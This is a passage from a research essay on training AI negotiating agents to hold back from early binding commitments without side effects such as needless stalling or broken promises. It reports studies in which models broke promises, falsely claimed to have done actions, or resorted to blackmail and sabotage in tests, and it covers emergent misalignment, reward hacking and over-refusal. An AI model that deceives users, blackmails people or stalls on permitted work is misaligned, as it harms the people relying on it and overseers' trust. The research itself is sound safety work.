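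*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) examines promises in Diplomacy, a board game known for betrayal. Four language models broke between 35.2% and 51.2% of their promises, according to another language model that judged the transcripts with moderate consistency. They broke 10 to 30% of promises to stay out of another player's way, but 66 to 76% of promises to support another player's units.

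Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most restrict them. A simpler difference is that doing nothing keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise of support. If restraint training makes an agent slow to act, promises to do something will probably be the first it fails to keep, and a test that only asked the agent to refrain from things would not detect those failures.

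Some promise-breaking rates are far lower. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute to a common pool. A Qwen model had the highest rate, breaking 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises, about ten times the rate of any other model. A developer can learn little by comparing a restrained agent with a published average because results vary so much.

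### Promises an agent cannot fulfil

A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to act tomorrow. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent models 293 requests for a later action, such as a reminder or a call back. Without any tools or information about when they would run, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their replies. They promised something they couldn't do in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. The automatic checker was sometimes too strict, but the failure rate was still at least 31.5% after every disputed case was settled in the models' favour.

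The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies, though it also served as the judge. It mostly told users that it couldn't do what they wanted. When the models had a scheduling tool, GPT-6.1 Sol still made very few empty promises, but it used an appropriate tool to set up what it had promised in only 34.8% of replies, compared with 54.8% for the smaller models. It often asked a question first, which might sometimes have led to a reminder later, but the test ended after one reply.

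Tang and colleagues also tried to reduce the failures. One method added firm instructions to the prompt, such as telling the model never to promise a later action it had not scheduled. Without tools, this cut the smaller models' failure rate by 40.6 percentage points. With a scheduler, it cut the rate by only 4.4 points, and the share of fulfillable requests that the models refused rose by 8.8 points. Another method checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite only the faulty ones. With a scheduler, this cut the failure rate by 12.5 points and raised needless refusals by only 0.8 points.

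A general instruction to be careful about promises therefore discouraged some good promises too, while checking promises individually discouraged far fewer of them. Restraint training might have the same problem if it teaches a broad reluctance to commit. Rewriting made the replies honest, but it didn't get the models to set the reminders.

### Who may release an agent from its promise

Philosophers of promising, such as David Owens, hold that the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants respect this in a simulated workplace chat. In a typical case, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and it agrees. Later, somebody says not to bother. That person might be Alice, a colleague she has put in charge of the decision, her manager, or a colleague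 with no say in the matter.

Smaller models tended to lose track of valid releases. After Alice, who had the authority to cancel, did so, Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69% of runs, often after acknowledging the message. Larger models tended to accept a cancellation from anyone. When a colleague cancelled directly with no authority to do so, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. Models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, in 8 to 64% of runs depending on the model, so a test has to separate forgetting a promise from wrongly accepting a release.

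The most relevant result for restraint is the effect of extra reasoning. When Wei and colleagues let smaller models think before responding, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out a promise after being properly released from it in 33% of runs instead of 67%, and Gemma did so in 9% instead of 53%. But without a policy on who could cancel a promise, the same models dropped more promises when people with no right to release them said they could. Thinking seems to have helped the models keep track of what had happened, but not work out whose permission counted. An agent that deliberates longer may therefore still need an explicit rule about who can release it from a promise.

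A one-paragraph policy cut GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of wrongly accepting a release from 28% to 1%. It said that only the requester, or someone the requester names, may cancel a promise. The policy did little for the smaller models that kept acting on a promise after being properly released from it. Keeping a written list of promises and updating it as things changed helped those models, but without the policy, the models often recorded cancellations from people who weren't allowed to cancel. With both the policy and the list, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases fully correctly, up from 49% with the policy alone.

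In the loading-slot example, the agent would see from such a list that the slot still belongs to the haulier and that only the haulier can give it up. The agent could then stay fully flexible about everything not on the list.

### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

Some binding commitments between rivals should be welcome to both sides. Safe Pareto improvements are an example, and they complicate restraint training because they are strategic and binding, like a locked demand, but can benefit the counterpart, like a promise.

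One kind uses a surrogate goal, which draws threats away from what the principal cares about, as in the money-burning experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which describes the surrogate goal as a "honeypot" for threats.

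Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the shipping company unless the company's agent gives up a berth. The adverts would cost the company $500. The agent gives in to 40% of such threats, and the rival always runs the adverts when the agent refuses. On average, each threat therefore costs the company 0.6 × $500 = $300 in damage from adverts and costs the rival 0.6 × $100 = $60.

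The company now gives its agent the surrogate goal of stopping the rival from burning the rival's own money. The agent treats a threat to burn $99 the same as a threat to spend $100 on the adverts. The rival prefers to threaten to burn money, because this works just as often and costs a dollar less when the agent refuses. The agent still gives in 40% of the time, but when it refuses, the company loses nothing. The rival's average cost falls slightly, to $59.40. The two sides didn't have to agree on who deserves the berth, nor did the company have to work out whether 40% was the right rate.

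The rival has to believe that the agent will respond this way, and the company has to match the two threats. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the parties usually won't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. For instance, if the company overestimates what the adverts would cost the rival, the rival may find the burning threat too expensive to use.

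Simulated conflict is another kind of safe Pareto improvement. The agents bargain as they would have anyway, but if talks fail, they simulate the fight and honour the result. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent. Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a price war, which would cost each company 30. On average, each would end up with 20 after a real price war and 50 after a simulated one.

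The loser of the simulation is left with nothing, but could expect 20 from starting the real price war. It will therefore honour the result only if it bound itself beforehand or can be trusted to keep its word. An agent that insists on reconsidering once it knows the outcome can't take part in such an arrangement.

### What it costs to delay cooperative commitments

The simplest risk of delay is that conflict may break out before the agent has adopted a safeguard. If a damaging conflict has a 2% chance of starting each month, an agent that deliberates for a year before adopting one has a 22% chance of being too late.

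With surrogate goals, the order of commitments may matter. Suppose the company fixes its agent's response to threats first, knowing that it will add the surrogate goal afterwards. Since refusing will soon cost it nothing, the company might tell the agent to give in only 5% of the time instead of 40%. This would make the rival's threats so much less effective that it would have no reason to cooperate, so it might keep threatening to run adverts. Each threat would then cost the company $475 on average, which is worse than having no surrogate goal at all. An agent that already has the surrogate goal when it decides how to respond has no such incentive to refuse more often, because it minds the burned money as much as the adverts.

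This is why DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may have to come before demands. If counterparts do insist on that order, an agent that postponed every commitment equally could still follow it, provided that nobody else fixed the agent's demands in the meantime. A principal that published a protective floor while the agent was still deliberating might unknowingly make that order impossible.

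DiGiovanni describes how a sensible-sounding rule against an AI changing its values without human approval could do similar harm. If a war between AIs killed all the humans, no one could give approval, so the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. A blanket rule against early commitment would also need exceptions, or it could defeat the purpose of restraint.

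The usual argument for waiting is also weaker here. An agent should put off locking in a demand because it doesn't yet know whom it will face, whereas a safe Pareto improvement is supposed to work whatever strategies the parties started with. But an agent can still learn something by waiting. Two agents may insist on different improvements and end up in a new dispute, and the designs can contain mistakes. DiGiovanni reports that an algorithm he and his colleagues published in 2024 needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. An agent that had irrevocably adopted the published version could not correct the flaw.

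So there is a case for considering these commitments early, before making any demands, but not for rushing into them. Training examples could teach this by showing agents that examine a safe Pareto improvement, check that the other side has reason to join, and then commit in time.

### Whether promises could become rarer but more reliable

A defender of restraint training could reply that an agent that thinks before committing will make fewer promises and keep more of them. This is plausible, and could even leave other people better off. Suppose 100 investors each ask the agent to promise them 15 in return for 10, and invest if it does.

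| | Promises made | Promises kept | Investors' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 64 (80%) | 160 |
| Rarer and more reliable | 50 | 45 (90%) | 175 |
| Much rarer and more reliable | 30 | 27 (90%) | 105 |

Investors gain slightly more from 50 reliable promises than from 80 less reliable ones, but they are worse off if the agent becomes too reluctant to make promises. If the original model kept only 60% of its promises, nobody would invest, and even 30 reliable promises would be an improvement.

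To find out which of these happens, researchers would need to give the model the same opportunities to make and keep promises before and after restraint training, and record how many promises it makes, how many it keeps and how much the recipients gain. They should also test a compute-matched baseline, which is a copy of the model given the same amount of other training, because any fine-tuning might change these numbers.

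An agent may keep a higher share of its promises simply because it now makes only easy ones. To check this, researchers could write the same promise into the conversation for every version of the model, as Wei and colleagues did, and then tempt the agent with a better offer. If the restrained version keeps more of these assigned promises, it has become more reliable. If it improves only on promises it chose to make, it has only become more selective about what it promises, which may still be useful.

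The tests would also have to be fairly large. If each promise is an independent trial, about 80 promises per version would usually be enough to detect a fall in the share kept from 80% to 60%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 per version.

Agents can become more honest about their plans without cooperating more. This happened when Shi and colleagues had Claude and GPT agents play the bill-splitting game together. In the first round, about 90% of the agents announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they all announced the expensive dish and ordered it, which would count as perfect behavior if measured only by how often they kept their word. Their average trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but they still earned 2 per round, when they could have earned 3 by all ordering the cheap dish.

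## Keeping the restraint narrow and checking for side effects

To avoid these side effects, a developer has to control how far the agent's restraint spreads. Restraint learned in negotiations over port berths should carry over to unfamiliar negotiations, such as one in which two cities' agents divide a river, but not to refunds, promises or ordinary refusals. A method that simply stops habits from spreading could defeat the purpose, because an agent that holds back only over berths would be of little use in the rare, high-stakes conflicts the training is meant for.

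Nobody appears to have tested the following methods on commitment restraint. Researchers developed most of them to stop a model trained on flawed data from becoming broadly harmful.

### Contrast examples

Developers can add contrast examples to the training data without changing the training method. These are cases that a model gets wrong if it has only learned to postpone. In the invented calculation with three characters, two such examples outweighed five deferrals. The best measurements of how well this works are for habits other than postponing.

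In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight models on flawed code and flawed legal, medical and security answers. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers, in amounts from 1% to 50%. Randomly chosen answers reduced broad misalignment only moderately and made the models less coherent. The researchers then chose answers to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the original model did. This gave the best overall results of the methods they compared. It prevented broad misalignment while still letting the models learn both harmless new tasks and the narrow flawed one.

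A developer could adapt this by training a copy of the agent to be passive, then choosing the everyday decisions that are least probable under the passive copy relative to the original. Those examples should distinguish prudence from indecision most clearly. However, many of the top-ranked answers in the experiment were refusals. Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out because they made the models more likely to answer general questions incoherently. An automatic search for the opposite of passivity might likewise return mostly snap decisions and teach the agent to be reckless.

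Contrast examples can also erase the restraint. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained a model mostly on answers written in French and in capital letters, and tried to keep the French but not the capitals. The model kept much of its French when a small set of corrective answers was in normally capitalised French. When the corrective answers were neither in French nor in capitals, it used hardly more French than before training. By analogy, if every contrast example shows an agent committing at once, the model may lose its restraint along with its stalling. Some examples should combine restraint with action, such as an agent that declines to commit to a demand but, in the same message, makes a revisable offer and confirms a promised delivery.

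The source of the training examples also matters. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen model on explanations rewritten by either GPT-4.1 or the Qwen model itself. GPT-4.1's versions taught the target trait more strongly but lowered the model's score on graduate-level science questions more. In a larger Qwen model, mixing in the model's own answers to unrelated questions from the start recovered most of the lost score and kept the trained behaviour. Adding them after the main training also recovered the score but weakened the behaviour. Developers therefore have some reason to mix restraint and contrast examples from the start, rather than make an agent passive and then try to repair it.

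### Penalising drift from the original model

KL regularisation changes what training optimises. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and this method penalises the trained model when its probabilities move away from the original model's:

total loss = error on the training examples + λ × KL divergence from the original model

The developer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. It also matters which cases the penalty covers. Suppose the original agent puts off 10% of blind lock-ins, and the developer wants it to put off 90%. If each decision is a simple choice between postponing and acting, the divergence is

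0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

If training also raises needless deferral on refunds from 2% to 6%, the divergence on refunds is only about 0.03. The restraint the developer wants produces a far larger divergence, so a penalty that covers both mostly discourages the restraint.

Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the training examples themselves. It prevented broad misalignment, but it also kept the models from learning the narrow flawed task and made it harder for them to learn a harmless arithmetic task that required behaviour very different from the original model's. The penalty may likewise make it hard to train restraint into an agent that normally obeys an order to lock in a demand.

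Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, applied the KL penalty to unrelated, neutral text instead. They compared several methods on nine pairs of traits, measuring how well each method kept the wanted trait and suppressed the unwanted one. The KL penalty did worst overall among the established methods, even though they used the best of three strengths for each pair.

They also explain why the penalty can look better in other studies. If the only trait that could spread is harmful, a method that blocks all spread gets a perfect score. Their test also required the wanted trait to spread, just as restraint must spread to work in unfamiliar negotiations.

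A developer could apply the penalty only to refunds, routine promises and other everyday decisions, leaving the model free to change in any negotiation. This targeted version seems promising but is untested, and it protects only the kinds of decision the developer thought to include. If the original model already leans towards inaction or breaks its promises, the penalty also discourages improvement, whereas contrast examples could encourage it.

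The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues report that after Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep a harmful habit narrow, a little more training without the penalty made the misalignment general.

### Inoculation prompting and conditionalization

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when training ends. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises a demonstration in which every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was added during training, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English afterwards. The model could produce the Spanish answers by following the instruction, so there was less pressure on it to change its language in general.

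The method has worked outside toy examples. In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Riché and colleagues, it reduced the broad misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75 to 90% during reinforcement learning at a company.

Stalling is harder to tell apart from restraint than Spanish is from capital letters, because a stalling agent and a restrained one can give the same answer. If the developer adds "Put off every decision you can" to the restraint examples, the instruction would account for every "not yet", and the model may learn no restraint at all. Inoculation is better suited to unwanted traits that accompany the delay, such as apology or self-doubt. For example, the instruction "You doubt your own competence" would account for an anxious tone but not for why the agent waited to see what its rival had filed.

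A more general problem is conditionalization, in which a trained trait appears only under prompts like those in training. Across seven setups that the Center on Long-Term Risk describes, Riché and Warncke found that training with one fixed prompt can tie any trait to that prompt, including the trait the developer wants to keep. Varying the prompt's wording helped the wanted trait appear in ordinary use, but also brought back more of the unwanted one.

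Restraint training could look safer than it is if the agent's behavior becomes tied to the training prompt, an effect called conditionalization. Suppose every training example opens with the same description of a high-stakes negotiation between AI agents. A tester who leaves out that description might find no stalling over refunds and conclude that the restraint is narrow. But without the description, the agent might not show restraint in negotiations either, and it might stall over refunds whenever a company's own instructions resemble the description. Tests should therefore measure both restraint and stalling, using some prompts that resemble the training prompt and some that don't.

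Inoculation can itself create such triggers. In tests by Riché and colleagues, inoculated models became more harmful under prompts that shared only a keyword or sentence structure with the training instruction. Even a prompt that negated the instruction, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", could bring the harmful behaviour back. An agent inoculated with an instruction to put off decisions might therefore stall when a manager tells it not to put off decisions.

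Stratified inoculation prompting, which Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced, is meant to prevent this by using a small set of clean examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. These examples come with varied prompts, some of which tell the model to avoid the unwanted behaviour. Only the remaining examples get the inoculation instruction. In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

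They tested six pairs of traits, including one where the unwanted trait was sycophancy. In all six, the models showed less of the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts than after standard inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation instruction helped less, so the varied prompts themselves contributed to the improvement. But across the full range of ordinary prompts, the models still showed more of the unwanted trait than models trained entirely on clean examples.

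Mistakenly sorting flawed examples in with the clean ones substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while the opposite mistake had little effect. A developer sorting restraint examples should therefore count one as clean only if it plainly shows no needless stalling. However, the researchers deliberately created their answers to be clean or flawed, and telling prudence from hesitation in real transcripts would be harder.

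Inoculation adapters replace the instruction with a small trained add-on to the model. The developer trains one add-on to show the unwanted trait, freezes it, and attaches it while a second add-on learns from the main data. Because the frozen add-on already supplies the unwanted trait, training pushes the second one less toward learning it. The developer then removes the frozen add-on. In the three setups where Riché and colleagues looked for unexpected triggers, the basic version added none. It also suppressed the unwanted trait strongly, but it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Variants that kept more of the wanted trait suppressed the unwanted one less and created some triggers, and the uncertainty in the averages was large. When training restraint, an add-on trained to stall would have the same problem as an instruction to stall, because it could supply the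 "not yet" answers and leave the second add-on little to learn.

### Teaching the reasons for restraint

A developer can also train the model on answers that explain why an action is right. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this on Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in tests that gave it a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the assistant's values and its reasons for acting, the rate fell to about 3%.

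What the model learned from conversations also carried over to its actions. In another dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The quality of the explanations mattered. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

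This is the most promising evidence that a developer could get restraint to work in unfamiliar negotiations. In training conversations, users could ask whether to lock in a demand, and the assistant could explain that if both sides do so without knowing what the other has done, neither may be able to back down. That reason doesn't apply to a refund that the company can reverse or to a promise that a haulier wants the agent to keep, so restraint shouldn't extend to those cases.

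A badly chosen reason could spread the wrong habit just as effectively. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box. When trained on examples alone, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. When each training answer began with "I always put my final answer in" a box, it boxed 94.5%. The researchers wanted the habit to spread, but a restraint dataset that repeats "I always keep my options open" could cause similar spread by accident.

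A reason can also limit where a model applies a behavior. In another of their experiments, the model learned to explain its concern for animals when giving advice about food, clothing and pests, and it still answered programming questions normally.

The content of the reason doesn't explain the whole effect. The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers when the sentence about boxes was replaced with a neutral remark that the question was one of a larger set, and the researchers don't know why. An experiment on reasons for restraint should therefore include a version with irrelevant sentences of similar length.

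Explanations can also teach deference. Kutasov and colleagues got their best training answers with an instruction that, among other things, told the model to leave the final decision to humans when it disagreed with a rule. Such deference makes sense for an AI tempted to sabotage a rival, but if it runs throughout a restraint dataset, an agent could learn to pass every refund decision to a manager.

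Later training may undo the restraint, whichever method the developer used to instil it. De la Fuente and Conmy found that harmless further fine-tuning could erase a trained behaviour without reducing the model's general ability. A company that adapts a restrained agent to customer service might remove the restraint without noticing, so the developer should repeat the tests after each later round of training.

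### Lessons from training a surrogate goal

In their surrogate-goal experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues taught models a bargaining disposition and included pointless threats in the training data as contrast examples. These examples mattered because, in preliminary trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions against this before they could measure anything else. After fine-tuning, the models generally did not give in to pointless threats more often than before. But every fine-tuned version was trained on the contrast examples, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

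The researchers taught the new disposition by recording how a model answered ordinary threats and using those answers as the correct responses to equivalent threats to burn money. GPT-3.5 did better across the tests when it learned from its own answers than from GPT-4's. This fits the finding that training a model on its own writing does less damage.

They also checked for changes in character by asking the models whether they agreed with statements typical of 22 different personas. Fine-tuning hardly changed the answers. Prompting a model to adopt the surrogate goal, instead of fine-tuning it, sometimes had worse side effects. It considerably lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more often, and it made GPT-4 refuse many more of the persona questions.

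The method with the fewest side effects used separate prompts to detect and translate threats to burn money. The unmodified model then answered the translated version without seeing the original, and answered everything else as usual.

A developer could build restraint in a similar way, with a separate check on each action before the agent takes it. The check would send the agent back to deliberate only if the action was irreversible, strategic and chosen without knowledge of the other side. Refunds would go through normally unless the check misfired.

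The check would confine restraint very precisely, but the agent would have learned nothing. The restraint would be gone if somebody ran the agent without the check, or if the agent built a successor that lacked one. The check could also miss an unfamiliar kind of commitment. Mild training could complement it by making the agent wary of blind lock-ins, and the check could catch those the agent still attempts.

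### An experiment with four versions of a model

To find out whether restraint training causes side effects, and whether contrast examples prevent them, researchers could compare four versions of one model:

| Version | Training cases | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | Nothing |
| Deferral only | Tempting early lock-ins, plus unrelated tasks | Putting off the lock-in, and doing the other tasks well |
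| Deferral plus contrast | The same lock-ins, plus contrast examples | Putting off the lock-in, and acting promptly or keeping promises in the contrast examples |
| Generic helpfulness | The same prompts as deferral plus contrast | General helpfulness |

The three trained versions should get equal amounts of reinforcement learning. The unrelated tasks make this possible without giving the deferral-only version more deferrals than the version with contrast examples.

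The helpfulness version copies a control that Jagadeesh and colleagues used in the OpenAI study. Its training scenarios feature the same greedy rivals as those of the version with contrast examples, so if both versions become suspicious of other agents, the cause is probably the scenarios rather than the reward for restraint. However, a judge of general helpfulness may favour obeying a manager who orders an immediate lock-in. That would make this version quicker to commit, and the restrained versions would look passive by comparison. Testing the helpfulness version against the untouched model would show whether this had happened.

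Researchers would then run all four versions through the same tests:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Needless deferral | How often the agent delays a choice that its principal can cheaply reverse |
| Loss to an adaptive opponent | The agent's loss and the rival's gain after the rival has trained against that version |
| Concession to empty pressure | The share of the surplus lost when only the counterpart's tone changes |
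| Ordinary promises | How many the agent makes, and how many it keeps |
| Self-description | What the agent reports about itself, and about AI agents in general, in separate sessions |

Each version's rival needs the same amount of training. Otherwise, one version might look safer only because its rival had less practice. Contrast examples should make the agent concede less to empty pressure, but there is little reason to expect them to help against a rival that really can commit first.

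The researchers also need to measure the restraint itself, both in port negotiations and in unfamiliar ones. Suppose they got these invented results:

| | Untouched | Deferral only | Deferral plus contrast | Generic helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts off blind lock-ins over berths | 10% | 95% | 93% | 12% |
| Puts off blind lock-ins in unfamiliar negotiations | 10% | 85% | 30% | 11% |
| Needlessly defers refunds | 1.5% | 9% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

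The contrast examples succeeded completely on refunds and berths, but the middle row shows that they also removed most of the restraint where it was needed. Testing only refunds and berths would have missed this. More varied negotiations in the training data, or better reasons, might restore the restraint.

The test cases should differ from the contrast examples in subject and format. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on scenarios resembling their test, its score on that test improved, but its behaviour in a separate audit did not. An agent trained on refund examples could pass a refund test and still stall over invoices.

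### How many conversations the tests need

Side effects in everyday use may be rare, which makes them hard to detect. In the OpenAI study, refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Suppose restraint training changed needless deferral by the same amount. The standard approximation for the number of independent conversations needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

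Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). Rates of 0.015 and 0.027 require about 2,200 conversations per version, or nearly 9,000 for all four.

With only 300 conversations per model, the researchers would expect four or five deferrals from one and eight from the other. They would detect the difference less than a fifth of the time, so finding no significant change would be very weak evidence that the deferral rate was unchanged.

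| Rate before training | Rate after training | Conversations needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.0% | 10,800 |
| 1.5% | 2.7% | 2,200 |
| 10% | 18% | 290 |

The rate rises by a factor of 1.8 in both of the last two rows. Researchers can therefore save a lot of effort by choosing borderline cases, in which the unmodified model already defers about 10% of the time. Such cases are good for detecting a side effect, but researchers need a sample of ordinary conversations to estimate how often users would encounter it.

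The calculation assumes the conversations are independent. Running 220 scenarios ten times each produces 2,200 conversations but less information than running 2,200 different scenarios once each, because an agent that stalls once in a scenario is likely to stall there again. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3, the researchers need 3.7 times as many conversations, or about 8,300. Riché and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own work, where some error estimates treat 480 answers to 48 questions as independent.

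Testing five measures also gives five chances of a false alarm. If the researchers compensate by using a 1% significance level for each measure, detecting the rise in deferral takes about 3,300 independent conversations per version.

Two models trained on the same data can turn out differently. For example, two of the eight runs meant to produce robust cooperators produced greedy models instead. More conversations can't make up for too few training runs, so researchers would need to repeat the training several times for each of the three trained versions and check that the difference between versions is larger than the difference between runs.

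If they still find no increase, they should report how large an increase they can rule out. With 2,200 independent conversations per version and a deferral rate of 1.5% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.7 percentage points either way, so an increase of half a point, or one extra stalled request in every 200, would still be possible.
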